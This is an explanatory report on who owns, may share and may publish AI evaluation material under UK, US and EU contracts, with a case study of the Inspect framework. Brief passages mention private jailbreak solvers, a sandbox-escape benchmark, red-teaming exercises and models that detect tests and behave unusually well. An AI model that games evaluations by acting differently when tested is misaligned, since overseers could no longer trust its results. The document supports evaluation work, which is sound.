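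The people who wrote evaluations under the fund run by Smarter Society may have had no contract with AISI. If Smarter Society commissioned the tests, each writer would have to transfer rights to Smarter Society, which would pass them to the government. AISI might discover a missing signature only when it tried to share the test. DSIT's notice doesn't set out how the money or the rights were to flow. AISI also hired the consultancy Capgemini for £1.875 million to support its work with outside developers of evaluations, according to DSIT (2025). Having each writer sign a short assignment directly to the Crown becomes more useful to AISI as the number of intermediaries grows.

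Under the RM6200 terms, the government appears to own the new work from the £5 million cyber and autonomy partnership, but special terms could have changed that, as they did for Faculty. The government also procured an earlier set of chemistry and biology benchmarks through RM6200, according to Stotles' *AI Safety Institute*.

In January 2025 DSIT told suppliers in a notice, *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework*, that it was considering a separate agreement, worth about £19.5 million over three years, for AISI's research. Such an agreement would let AISI write one set of ownership terms for evaluations instead of adapting the government's general terms for AI purchases.

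### Grants and bounties

A grant usually leaves the evaluator with more rights than a contract does. The British government's model grant agreement lets the recipient own what it creates and gives the department a free, worldwide licence, which it may sub-license, to use the material in the funded work and other projects. If Quillback wrote its tasks under a grant on those terms, it could sell them afterwards, and AISI could still run them and probably share them with CAISI for a joint project.

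AISI's Challenge Fund offered researchers around the world £50,000 to £200,000 per project, including for new evaluations. DSIT (2025) lists an international grant agreement among the application papers but does not reproduce its terms or mention any duty to publish results or release code. A recipient that owned its harness could release it and could also publish its test questions, so AISI would need a separate agreement to keep any held-out questions secret.

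Bounties, such as those in AISI's 2024 programme, fall between grants and contracts. Paying a bounty does not by itself transfer copyright. Unless the task's writer signs an assignment, AISI has only the licence in the programme's rules or, if the rules don't include one, a narrow implied licence like Classic FM's. A writer who keeps the copyright can submit a similar task elsewhere, which is a risk if the same people write for AISI and for model developers.

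### The European Commission's terms

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. In 2025 it invited bids for €9.08 million of technical assistance with AI safety, divided into six lots. Five lots covered particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and wider harms to society. The work included modelling these risks and building tools to evaluate them. The sixth lot, which is close to what Quillback sells, covered an interface for evaluating AI agents, with software and infrastructure to run many benchmarks.

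The Commission's tenders normally include a draft contract based on its model service contract. The model's general conditions give the Union worldwide ownership of the "results", including all intellectual property rights in new material that the contractor produces specifically for the Commission. The transfer takes effect when the contractor delivers the results and the Commission approves them. The price covers the transfer, so the contractor cannot ask for a royalty later.

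Pre-existing materials stay with their owner, but the contractor gives the Commission a free, irrevocable licence to use any that are included in the results. The Commission may sub-license them to people and organisations that work for it or cooperate with it, but only for their work for the Union. The contractor must also list the pre-existing rights in what it delivers and, if asked, prove that it had permission to include them.

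The general conditions give the contractor no commercial licence to the new work. In this respect they resemble RM6200 and are stricter than the Short Form. A contract's special conditions can change this. A bidder for one of the AI Office's lots would have to ask about them before the deadline, because the Commission has little freedom to renegotiate once it has chosen a winner.

### Quillback in London and Brussels

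Suppose AISI hires Quillback under the Short Form terms it used for Gray Swan, and the AI Office orders the same work under the Commission's general conditions. As before, the listed deliverables are the transcripts and the report.

| Part | AISI, Short Form | AI Office, Commission's general conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Quillback owns; AISI has a licence but no copy | Quillback owns; the Commission gets a licence only to parts that appear in the deliverables |
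| Scheduling module | The Crown owns new code written for the contract; Quillback owns the rest | Quillback probably owns all of it, since it never delivers it |
| 120 tasks | The Crown owns; Quillback may exploit them commercially | The Union owns the task text that appears in the transcripts |
| Answer keys | The Crown owns, and AISI can demand a copy | Quillback probably owns, unless the contract lists them |
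| Prompts tuned to the model | The Crown owns; Quillback may exploit them commercially | The Union owns the text that appears in the transcripts |
| Transcripts and report | The Crown owns any copyright that Quillback can transfer | The Union owns any copyright that Quillback can transfer |

The contract terms differ most on answer keys. Under the Short Form, the Crown owns new work whether or not the supplier delivers it. The supplier must also hand over "Government Data", which includes text the contract requires the supplier to generate, within ten working days of a written request. This duty continues after the contract ends, whereas an American agency would have three years to place its order. Under the Commission's conditions, ownership passes on delivery and approval, so the AI Office could pay for 120 tasks and receive neither the answer keys nor the rights in them. It should list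 the keys, rubrics and task files as deliverables.

Neither contract has a category for mixed funding. Under the Short Form, rights in the scheduling module depend on whether Quillback developed the new code independently or under the contract, and its spending is only evidence of which it did. The clause requires both sides to keep a record of new intellectual property during the work. Quillback should use that record to state, before starting work, that the module is its own product and that AISI has not ordered it.

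Unlike the US civilian clause, the Short Form has no exception for minor modifications, so if Quillback fixes a bug in the old harness because AISI's tests need it, the Crown arguably owns the fix. The Short Form's commercial licence lets Quillback keep the fix in its product, but under the RM6200 terms Quillback would need AISI's permission to keep using it after the contract ended. AISI would be unlikely to insist on this, but a bank considering buying the harness might ask who owned all of it.

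Quillback also takes on more risk from other people's material than it might expect. Under the Short Form, it needs AISI's approval before using anything a third party owns, which on a strict reading includes every free library in the harness. If one of its subcontracted experts never signed over the copyright in some tasks and later sued AISI, Quillback would have to cover the loss, and the contract's cap on most liabilities, set at 125 percent of the price, would not apply.

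Sharing with allies is easier than under the American licences, at least for the tasks. AISI owns the tasks and could send them to CAISI, with a sub-licence for as much of Quillback's older material as CAISI needed to use them. It could not send the harness itself, because it has no copy and the harness is not Government Data. The AI Office could share the transcripts it owns, but any of Quillback's older instructions inside them carry the narrower licence. AISI would have to ask Quillback before using those instructions in a test on behalf of British ministers, because that would not be work for the Union.

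Quillback would find the tasks easier to resell after the British contract than after the European one. AISI can order it to erase Government Data, but not data that Quillback owns or holds under a licence, and the commercial licence seems to cover the tasks. If AISI wants the questions to stay secret, it should replace the commercial licence with the term it negotiated with Faculty, or exclude the tasks from the licence. The European contract limits reuse more, so Quillback should ask the AI Office for a written licence to reuse any general-purpose code it delivers.

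## Open-sourcing a government test framework: the case of Inspect

A government that owns its testing software can release it as open source, as AISI did with Inspect, its framework for building and running evaluations. Evaluators and AI companies in several countries now use Inspect. AISI probably needed few permissions to release it, because one of its own engineers led the project. An agency that wants to publish a contractor's test harness has to get more permissions first.

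### The release in May 2024

AISI announced the open-source release of Inspect on May 10, 2024. In the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, said she had approved the release. The government wanted evaluators around the world to test models consistently, and hoped that start-ups, universities, AI developers and other governments would build on the code. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, called the release a way to "contribute back" to open projects such as Pythia and OLMo, whose makers publish their training data and code.

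J.J. Allaire, the engineer who led the project, also argued in *Case Study* (Allaire, 2024) that open-sourcing Inspect would let outside researchers check its methods and results, which would help win the trust of policymakers who were sceptical of AI.

The code may have been public a few weeks before the announcement. Interoperable Europe's *Inspect, the UK government backed open source AI testing platform* (2024) dates the launch to April, and the AI Security Institute's package listing, *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), includes versions from April 3.

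### Who wrote Inspect, and who owns it

Allaire had earlier founded RStudio, a company that makes tools for data scientists. *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (Husain, 2025) reports that Allaire developed Inspect during a sabbatical with AISI. He has since founded Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, and the UK AI Security Institute now names itself and Meridian as Inspect's developers. Interoperable Europe also credits the Incubator for AI, another British government team, but the press release mentions that team only when discussing plans for further tools.

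Ecosyste.ms' *inspect-ai*, an entry in a database of scientific software, records 1,613 changes to the code proposed by 155 accounts up to about September 2025. Two accounts in Allaire's name proposed 655 of them, or 41 percent, and one other account proposed 345. Several of the other busiest accounts have AISI, DSIT or an older department in their names. The figures suggest a small core team with many occasional helpers, but they are only a rough guide because a spelling correction counts as much as a major feature.

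The package listing names AISI as the author, but the code its civil servants wrote is Crown copyright. Allaire described himself in 2024 as a staff engineer at AISI, which suggests his early work is Crown copyright too. If he was formally a contractor or on loan from another employer, the Crown would have needed a signed assignment to own the copyright in that work.

Code by Meridian's staff belongs to Meridian unless an agreement with AISI transfers it. Other outside contributors normally keep the copyright in their changes and license them on the project's terms, which is the default on GitHub, where AISI hosts the code. Inspect therefore probably has dozens of copyright owners. This causes little trouble because each has given everyone the same broad permission. But AISI could not practically withdraw the versions already released, or stop Meridian from developing a separate version.

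### Public framework, private tests

An Inspect evaluation is a short Python file that combines a dataset, one or more solvers and a scorer. Each can come from a different software package, including one that only AISI has. A private package can therefore import the public framework without the framework containing any trace of it.

Husain describes an example from one of Allaire's talks, in which AISI had an internal package of jailbreaks called "sheppard". Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. A security evaluation could import one as a solver and run it just before the step that calls the model. Only people with the private package can see the jailbreak, even though anyone can see how Inspect runs a solver.

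The simulated computers in a cyber task are also separate from Inspect. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that Inspect runs outside them and sends in the commands the model requests. AISI can publish this mechanism without publishing the networks it builds for its own tests. It has also divided a single benchmark, which tests whether models can break out of a sealed environment. It released scenarios based on known types of weakness and kept a private set for its own use.

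Inspect's logs can undo this separation. For every item, the log viewer displays the prompt, the target answer, the model's answer and the score, and one command turns a set of logs into a website. A team that publishes its full logs therefore also publishes the answer key. The agency that hired Quillback forgot to list the answer keys as a deliverable, but it would have received them if Quillback had used Inspect and delivered the complete logs as its transcripts.

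### What AISI released later, and what it kept

In November 2024 AISI released Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* says AISI created it with the nonprofit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute because many organisations were separately rewriting the same benchmarks. Some tests of AI agents had been slow and complicated to set up, and a user could now run them with a single command.

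Inspect Evals consists mostly of tests that others had already published. According to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), the maintainers favored well-cited benchmarks that came from major laboratories or academic groups and were still hard for the best models. The collection grew from dozens of tests at launch to more than 200 by June 2026.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) released its sandboxing toolkit in August 2025. The toolkit includes three plugins that isolate a model's actions from the evaluator's own computers, and guidance on how much isolation a test needs. One plugin runs on Kubernetes, a system for managing many small virtual environments. AISI's *A Kubernetes Sandbox Environment for Inspect* says AISI designed this plugin around its own infrastructure, so other organisations may have to adapt it. AISI says it used Inspect Cyber, a package for writing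 cyber tests, internally for several months before releasing it.

The engineering playbook followed on June 18, 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* describes it as a guide to the whole system around a test: the framework, the isolated environments, the connections to model providers, the platform researchers work on, and the supercomputers that run large open-weight models. The playbook links to code only "where it exists", and AISI calls the release "parts of the research stack". Another institute could copy the design, but it would have to build or buy some of the components and write its own secret tests.

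### What the MIT licence allows

The MIT licence lets anyone copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell the software, according to *UK's AI Safety Regulation Tool is Now Open-Source* (Rudra, 2024). The only condition is that every copy or substantial part of the software must include the copyright notice and the licence text. The licence also disclaims all warranties and liability, so a company that relied on a wrong score caused by a bug could not easily sue AISI.

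Users have no duty to share their changes. A company could improve Inspect, keep the improvements secret and sell the result, as long as it kept the notice.

The licence does not mention patents. Many lawyers think that permission to "use" and "sell" software implies permission under any patent the licensor holds on it, but courts have rarely ruled on this. The uncertainty matters because Inspect includes code from outside contributors. If a company contributed a feature covered by its own patent, other users would have no written promise that the company would not sue them. The uncertainty hardly matters for code written by civil servants, since a government that gives software away is unlikely to sue its users.

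Apache 2.0, another permissive licence, deals with this problem by having each contributor grant a patent licence for its own contributions. A user who sues over patents in the software loses that licence. But users have slightly more paperwork, because they must mark the files they change and keep certain notices.

A copyleft licence such as the GPL would have served a different aim, which is to keep improved versions open.

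| Question | MIT | Apache 2.0 | GPL version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May a company sell a closed version? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Must users share their changes? | No | No | Only with people to whom they give a copy |
| Do contributors license their patents? | Not expressly | Yes | Yes |

The GPL would have had less effect on Inspect than the table suggests, because most evaluators run a harness on their own machines and never distribute it. A stricter version, the Affero GPL, also applies when people use a modified program over a network, so it would cover a company that sold access to an improved Inspect as an online service.

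Either copyleft licence could have caused difficulties for secret tests. The foundation that publishes the GPL considers a program and the GPL code it links to to be one combined work. If that is right, AISI would have to license a private task that imports Inspect under the GPL whenever it gave the task to another organisation, such as CAISI, which could then publish it. AISI could make an exception for its own code, but not for other contributors' code. A permissive licence was therefore the better choice for a framework meant to run confidential tests. Apache 2.0 would have had the same advantage and given users clearer protection against patent claims.

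### Who uses it

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, stopped developing its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect and now writes all its new evaluations in Inspect. It told the AI Security Institute that Inspect had features "which would take us months to build ourselves". METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, contributes code to Inspect and has built its own open-source platform on top of it.

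The AI Security Institute (AISI) helped CAISI, METR and Apollo adopt the sandboxing plugins. According to an AISI engineer's statement on the funding website Manifund, CAISI also based its version of CyBench, a set of cyber tasks, on the one in Inspect Evals. It didn't need a negotiated licence or a government agreement to do so.

Husain names Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Grok's developer among the users of Inspect. Anthropic also made Petri, an open-source tool that tests models for tendencies such as deception. The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists Petri among the packages that extend Inspect and now relies on it when testing whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri over to Meridian Labs so that no AI company controls it.

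Inspect had more than 50 contributors in November 2024 and more than 240 by June 2026. Ecosyste.ms counted 286 forks (separate copies that users make to change the code) around September 2025, and Good First Issue's *UKGovernmentBEIS/inspect_ai* counted 550 in June 2026. Ecosyste.ms also recorded 1.9 million downloads in one month, but this is a poor measure of the number of users, because automated systems often download a package again each time they run.

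Most accounts of adoption come from AISI or from people who work with it, and they include no organisations that tried Inspect and gave it up, and no figure for the money saved. Apollo's decision to switch to Inspect is the strongest evidence, because Apollo already had a working framework and took on the work of switching.

### Training to the test

Jay Bailey, who leads the technical work on Inspect Evals, accepts the objection that publishing a test lets developers train on it. He suggests that before releasing a test, its author should ask, "Would I be okay if frontier AI companies trained on this?" He thinks the answer may be yes for a test of moral reasoning, since better moral reasoning is welcome, but may be no for a test of advanced mathematics.

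The objection applies more to tests than to the framework. Inspect contains no answers to memorise, and most of the benchmarks in Inspect Evals were already public. The collection does make it easier to train models on them, because a task with an automatic scorer can also be used for training. But a large AI company could write such a scorer itself in a few days, while a small evaluator might not have the staff to do so.

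A public framework may also help a model detect that it is being tested. Inspect's standard prompts and tool descriptions are on the internet, so they can enter training data. Anthropic reports that models can often detect a test from its artificial details, and a model that does so may behave unusually well. Evaluators can replace the standard wording with private versions, and should do so especially for tests of behavior.

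### Who pays for the upkeep

AISI has to keep Inspect working for its own tests whether or not anyone else uses it. Publishing it adds the work of answering questions and reviewing other people's changes. AISI's team or its partners issued ten new versions in September 2026.

The difficulties are easier to see in Inspect Evals, which AISI has paid Arcadia Impact to maintain since January 2025. By September of that year, Arcadia had delivered about £110,000 of work. It then asked AISI to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff but got 1.2, down from 1.5, because of AISI's budget limits and a new requirement to include value-added tax in the price. Arcadia estimated that it had a third less engineering time than it needed just to answer bug reports and proposed changes promptly, and it asked donors on Manifund for $50,000.

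Users were already noticing problems, and six people at AISI and two at CAISI gave Arcadia detailed comments that month. Some tests crashed and others produced wrong scores without warning, so staff checked the code themselves before they trusted it. For a government that uses such tests before a model's release, a silent error is worse than a missing test. An update to an outside software library had also stopped some tests from working.

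Donors provided the $50,000. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued that a large funder should give hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. According to the AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the London nonprofit Generality Labs now maintains the collection and accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance. Others can report faults or list their own tests in a register. Reviewing strangers' code takes time, and a small team may reasonably decide that much of it isn't worth reviewing.

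Outside help can still be valuable. One developer with a small grant spent seven months on the project and got 28 changes accepted into Inspect, according to Manifund, and Meridian based one of its own packages on his work. An agency that publishes a harness should therefore expect to share the upkeep with outside contributors and should budget for at least one engineer to review changes. If a partner such as Meridian closed, the MIT licence would let AISI continue with the existing code.

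### Before an agency publishes a contractor's code

Suppose an agency wants to release a complete harness that Quillback wrote for it. It would need to take these steps:

1. Find out who owns each part and whether the agency may release it to the public. Ownership is enough, and so are unlimited rights, unless the US civilian clause's limit on public distribution of software applies. Government purpose rights are not enough until they expire. In Britain, the Crown may own the new code but have only a licence to use the older code that it depends on.
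2. Check that Quillback's employees, subcontractors and freelancers have transferred the rights that Quillback promised.
3. List the open-source components. If one of them is under the GPL, the agency cannot release the combined program under the MIT licence alone.
4. Ask about patents. A US contractor can usually keep the patent on an invention it makes under a federal contract, and the government's own licence covers only government use. Members of the public who download the harness would need a patent licence from Quillback.
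5. Remove passwords, server addresses, the model developer's confidential information and any held-out items. The agency must also remove them from the code's stored history, where deleted files remain readable. Starting a new repository without the old history is usually safer.
6. Get clearance from the officials responsible for security and export controls, since nobody can recall the code afterwards.
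7. Decide who will grant the licence. If Quillback still owns the copyright, the cleanest solution is for Quillback to release the code itself under the agreed licence.

Most of these steps are cheaper at the start of a contract than at the end. The agency can name the licence in the contract, require Quillback to keep private material in a separate package, and make publishing the code a deliverable. A bidder that dislikes those terms can raise its price or decline to bid.

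### Federal employees' code and the SHARE IT Act

Inspect would have a different legal status if NIST's staff had written it. Under the US Copyright Act (17 U.S.C. 105), works that federal employees prepare as part of their official duties have no copyright in the United States. Anyone there could remove NIST's name from the code and sell it. NIST could not use copyright to enforce the MIT licence's one condition, that copies keep the copyright and licence notice, or to impose a copyleft licence.

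Section 105 covers only the US government's works, so the British Crown can enforce its copyright in Inspect in an American court, although NIST could not do the same for its own code. It also does not stop the US government from claiming copyright abroad, and federal agencies often attach a notice that covers foreign users. When federal employees modify someone else's code, only their own changes are free of copyright, so if CAISI's staff adapted the CyBench code from Inspect Evals, they still had to keep the original notice.

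Contractors are not federal employees, so section 105 does not affect copyright in code that Quillback writes. The SHARE IT Act, which President Biden signed in December 2024, does affect who may see that code, because it requires federal agencies to share custom-developed code with one another. An agency must keep the code in a repository that other agencies' employees can access, and publish a basic description of the code. When it hires a company to develop custom software, it must obtain rights that let the whole federal government use and modify the new code.

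Custom-developed code includes code that federal employees write as part of their duties and code that contractors produce under federal contracts, but not commercial software or throwaway experiments. Quillback's older harness would probably fall outside the Act. New code in the scheduling module would fall within it to the extent that the agency could separate that code and obtain unlimited rights in it.

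The Act exempts classified code, code written mainly for national security systems, and code from the intelligence agencies. It also exempts code that an agency could withhold under the Freedom of Information Act, which can protect a contractor's trade secrets. An agency's chief information officer may also exempt code if another law, such as an export control law, restricts sharing it, or if sharing it would put someone's privacy at risk.

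Code is not exempt from the duty to share merely because it belongs to a secret test. A plain table of questions and answers is not source code, so the duty would probably not cover it. But the scripts that build a simulated network are source code, and they may reveal the flaws a model has to find. Before ordering such scripts, CAISI would need to decide whether one of the exemptions covered them or whether other agencies could have access.

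The Act does not require agencies to publish their code. An agency can comply by keeping the code in a private repository that only federal employees can open, and foreign institutes such as AISI gain no right to use it. CAISI could therefore pay for a new harness, share it with the Departments of Energy and Defense as the law requires, and never release it to outside researchers who want to check its scores.

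## Who may publish the results

An agency may publish an evaluation's results even if it keeps the harness private. Under the standard US civilian clause, the evaluator can publish them too, unless the contract forbids it. In the best-known cases, however, promises to developers and decisions by officials have affected publication more than data rights have.

### The contractor's right to publish

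Paragraph (d) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Rights in Data-General* (2014), the standard clause 52.227-14, lets a contractor release and publish any data that it first produced or specifically used in the work. The agency's unlimited rights do not change this, because both sides may publish the same material. If Quillback's award adds nothing to the clause, the company can post its scores as soon as it computes them, without showing the agency a draft. It can also post the 120 tasks and their answer keys, even though the agency paid for the test.

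The right to publish has three exceptions. Federal law can forbid publication, for example through export controls or national security rules. The contract can expressly forbid it. If a contractor receives data for the work that carries restrictive markings, it must follow those markings unless the contracting officer authorises otherwise in writing.

The exception for marked material may not protect much evaluation material. If a developer sends Quillback a technical manual stamped "confidential", Quillback must keep it confidential. But the model's replies arrive over the internet unmarked, and Quillback's own harness records them, so the developer would need a separate agreement to keep them private. Similarly, if agency officials give Quillback their own secret questions without marking them, those questions become data "specifically used" in the work, and paragraph (d) lets Quillback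 publish them.

### Extra protection for universities

Universities have a stronger right to publish than other contractors. The *FAR Overhaul* text of section 27.404-4 forbids agencies from restricting a university's reporting of unclassified basic or applied research, except as a statute provides. An agency may limit publication by other contractors as far as its own supplement to the FAR allows, if it writes the limits into the contract.

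The protection covers only universities and colleges, so a nonprofit evaluator such as METR would not have it. If CAISI ordered the same study from METR and from a university, it might be able to demand a veto over METR's paper but not over the university's. CAISI could probably still ask to comment on the university's draft, since that would not stop the university from publishing.

Agencies may restrict the release of university software that is ready for practical use or that the university is developing for such use. A university could therefore publish the scores and methods of a cyber evaluation while the agency withheld the harness, and readers could not repeat the tests.

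The software exception probably does not cover the tasks, because a table of questions and answers is a database. A university could argue that the tasks are part of its results, and the agency would have no clear power to stop it from publishing them. An agency that wants university researchers to run a secret test would be safer writing the questions itself and giving them to the researchers with restrictive markings.

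### Contracts that require approval

Defense contracts often reverse the civilian rule. The DFARS clause *Disclosure of Information* (252.204-7000, 2016) bars a contractor from releasing any unclassified information about the contract or a related program outside its own organisation, unless the information is already public or the contracting officer has approved its release in writing.

The clause also exempts fundamental research, but only if the contracting officer has determined in writing that the project qualifies. The project must not involve "covered defense information", a class of unclassified material that contractors have to safeguard. The department revised the clause's treatment of such projects in a separate rule, DoD (2013). A study of how models plan long tasks might qualify, but a test of whether a model can break into military networks almost certainly would not.

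A contractor must ask for approval at least 10 business days before the proposed release and explain what it will release, where and why. If Quillback wants to present its results at a workshop on Monday, March 15, 2027, it must apply by March 1 for the presentation. It also needs approval before it submits the paper, perhaps months earlier, because the workshop's reviewers are outsiders too. The clause sets no deadline for the officer's answer and doesn't list acceptable reasons for refusing. Subcontractors must accept similar terms and send their requests through Quillback.

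The model's developer is also outside Quillback's organisation, so the clause, read literally, requires an officer's approval before Quillback can send the developer a draft report to check for mistakes. Quillback should get that approval when it signs the contract.

Quillback cannot show a journalist the scripts that build the simulated networks, even if it owns the copyright in them. The defense office has unlimited rights in the test results, so it can publish the transcripts whenever security rules and its own promises allow.

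The clause was still in the codified rules in March 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *Disclosure of information* (2026). It also appears in modified forms, such as a version posted by the defense company Textron Systems in which an "Agreement Officer" gives the approval. That title usually indicates something other than an ordinary procurement contract. An evaluator should therefore look for the clause's wording as well as its number.

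Civilian agencies can get a similar result with the special works clause, 52.227-17, under which a contractor needs permission to use or release what it made.

British standard terms usually forbid a supplier from publicising its contract without the buyer's consent. Under the RM6200 terms, the Crown also owns the report, and the supplier may use it only for the contract. Quillback could not reprint the report it wrote, so far as those terms apply, though copyright would not stop it from repeating the scores alone. AISI said in February 2024 that it would keep its detailed methods confidential and publish selected results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and national security information.

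### What the developer can keep confidential

A developer that provides access to an unreleased model can require secrecy in return. This condition binds whoever agreed to it, even if the contract between the agency and the evaluator allows publication. Suppose an agency has unlimited rights in Quillback's transcripts but has promised the developer not to disclose them. Publishing them would break that promise, though it would not violate Quillback's rights. Unlimited rights allow the agency to publish but don't require it to, so it can keep its promise.

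Developers' standard terms for released models are usually milder. They often forbid customers to use a model's output to build a competing model, but generally allow them to publish it. Some business software licences ban publishing benchmark results without the seller's approval. The practice dates from the 1980s, when the database company Oracle objected to tests by the computer scientist David DeWitt. An evaluator should check for such a ban before testing.

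CAISI's access to unreleased models depends on agreements with their developers. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first two on August 29, 2024. Under these agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI would give CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after release, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The announcement does not specify who may publish the findings. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the agreements as not legally binding.

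If so, a developer might be unable to sue over a breach of the memorandum alone. But a separate nondisclosure agreement could be binding, and federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority commit a crime. Because testing is voluntary, the developer could also refuse to give the agency access to its next model, which is probably the developer's most effective threat.

On May 5, 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none, and the agreements allowed testing in classified environments.

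Both arrangements make the tests more informative but the results harder to publish. Transcripts from a model without safeguards may contain dangerous instructions, and results from a classified environment need a security review no matter who owns them. NIST described the agreements as a way to share information, support voluntary product improvements and inform the government, but did not mention public reports.

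### Evaluations that the institutes published

The American and British institutes have nevertheless published some results for leading American models. They released joint reports on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 that December, each within a month of the model's public release. The developers had cooperated with the tests, and there was much less reason for secrecy once customers could use the models. Confidentiality seems only to have delayed these reports.

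CAISI was freer to publish results about the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download. It published its first DeepSeek evaluation on September 30, 2025. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek underperformed in areas such as accuracy, security and cost efficiency, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. It published another in 2026. CAISI needed no access agreement for these tests, so it presumably owed DeepSeek no confidentiality.

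Policy therefore decided the outcome, and a report that American models were ahead suited the administration. This difference in access may also skew what the public learns, because CAISI can publish an unflattering result about a downloadable Chinese model at once but may need an American developer's consent to publish one about an unreleased American model.

Agencies can also share results without publishing them. By August 2024 the British and American institutes had a memorandum of understanding on joint work, according to FedScoop. The British institute had tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that summer and passed the results to its American counterpart. An access agreement should list such recipients, because a promise to keep results "within the government" would not cover a foreign institute.

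Another option is to publish the scores without naming the models. In May 2024 the British institute released results for five models identified only by colours. Readers could learn roughly what leading models could do, but not which product to avoid.

### The red-teaming report of 2024

In *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024), NIST promised to give all the evaluation data to participants in the testing program and to make the tools, methods and metrics public. Developers who entered their applications had to follow a data transfer agreement.

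In September and October 2024 the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran an online exercise with ARIA. It enrolled 457 "red teamers", people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser invent facts, and a television guide reveal plot twists.

A second exercise took place at CAMLIS, a cybersecurity conference, on October 24–26. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that the organisers chose red teamers from the 30 highest scorers online. Four model owners submitted office software for testing, including a system that generates video. The red teamers tried to cause failures in six categories of risk and judged whether NIST's own guide to generative AI risks was useful for such work.

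According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, around 40 researchers took part in the two-day event and found 139 new ways to make the systems fail. The government never published the results. A participant's blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), confirms that the group wrote a report on the weaknesses it found and the attacks it used. The writer notes that this was in January 2025, the month a new president took office, and invites readers to draw their own conclusions.

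The Decoder attributes the silence to reported political pressure. The exact reason is uncertain because the evidence comes from participants and the press, but that evidence points to a policy decision. Nobody appears to have blamed a dispute over copyright or the model owners' secrets.

The plan's promise of openness did little to help, because NIST could revise the plan at any time, and the plan covered the ARIA pilot but did not clearly cover the conference exercise. Outsiders who helped write the report may own the copyright in their own passages, but this would not release them from any confidentiality terms they had accepted. When Kennedy and colleagues described the conference exercise a year later, they still referred to its sponsor as "an undisclosed U.S. government partner".

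An evaluator can reduce this risk with a contract term that lets it publish if the agency has not done so by a certain date. For example, the agency might have 60 days after receiving the report to ask for specific cuts. After that, Quillback could publish the rest, even if new officials had lost interest in the project.

### Freedom-of-information requests

Members of the public can try to force publication under the US Freedom of Information Act, which normally gives an agency 20 working days to reply to a request. But the Act covers only "agency records". In *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), the Supreme Court held that these are records that an agency has created or obtained, and that it controls when the request arrives.

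Results that stay with a contractor usually don't count as agency records, even if public money paid for them. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), doctors wanted the raw data from a federally funded study of diabetes treatments. The government had a right to obtain the data from the researchers but had never used it. The Supreme Court held that the data were therefore not agency records.

By the same reasoning, the public cannot request Quillback's answer keys just because an agency has the right to order them. If the agency does order them, the public might be able to request them, because the agency would then hold a copy with unlimited rights. An agency that wants to keep its test secret should consider this before ordering the keys.

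A 2007 amendment extends the Act to records that a contractor maintains for an agency for records management. If Quillback stored CAISI's own archive of past transcripts, for example, the Act would still cover those files. A separate law, which does not apply to contracts, covers some research data from grants to universities and other nonprofits, but only if the agency used the published findings to develop a rule or other action with the force of law.

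Even if a record is within the Act, an exemption may apply. The main grounds for withholding evaluation material are as follows.

| What the agency wants to protect | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| A company's confidential information | Exemption 4 | Sections 41 and 43 |
| National security | Exemption 1, if properly classified | Sections 23 and 24 |
| Secrecy that another law requires | Exemption 3 | Section 44 |
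| Internal advice and drafts | Exemption 5 | Sections 35 and 36 |
| Research awaiting publication | No general exemption | Sections 22 and 22A |
| Information from a foreign government | Exemption 1, if properly classified | Section 27 |

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from a "person", which includes a company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

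A developer's technical description of an unreleased model would normally qualify. Scores computed by CAISI staff are less certain to qualify because the agency generated them, though it could argue that they reveal what the developer supplied in confidence. Quillback's tasks are less likely to qualify because Quillback delivered them under a clause that lets the government publish them, so it can hardly claim an assurance of privacy.

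An agency's written promise of confidentiality helps show that Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act applies, but it cannot override the Act. Before releasing material that a company has marked confidential, the agency must normally notify the company, which can object and then sue to stop the release. A request can also shorten a dispute over markings, because the Federal Acquisition Regulation lets an agency's freedom-of-information rules reduce the 60 days a contractor normally has to justify a restrictive marking.

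No exemption in the US Freedom of Information Act specifically protects test questions. Agencies once used Exemption 2 to withhold internal material that could help people evade the rules, but the Supreme Court ended that use in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011). An agency that wants to withhold unclassified held-out test items needs another legal basis.

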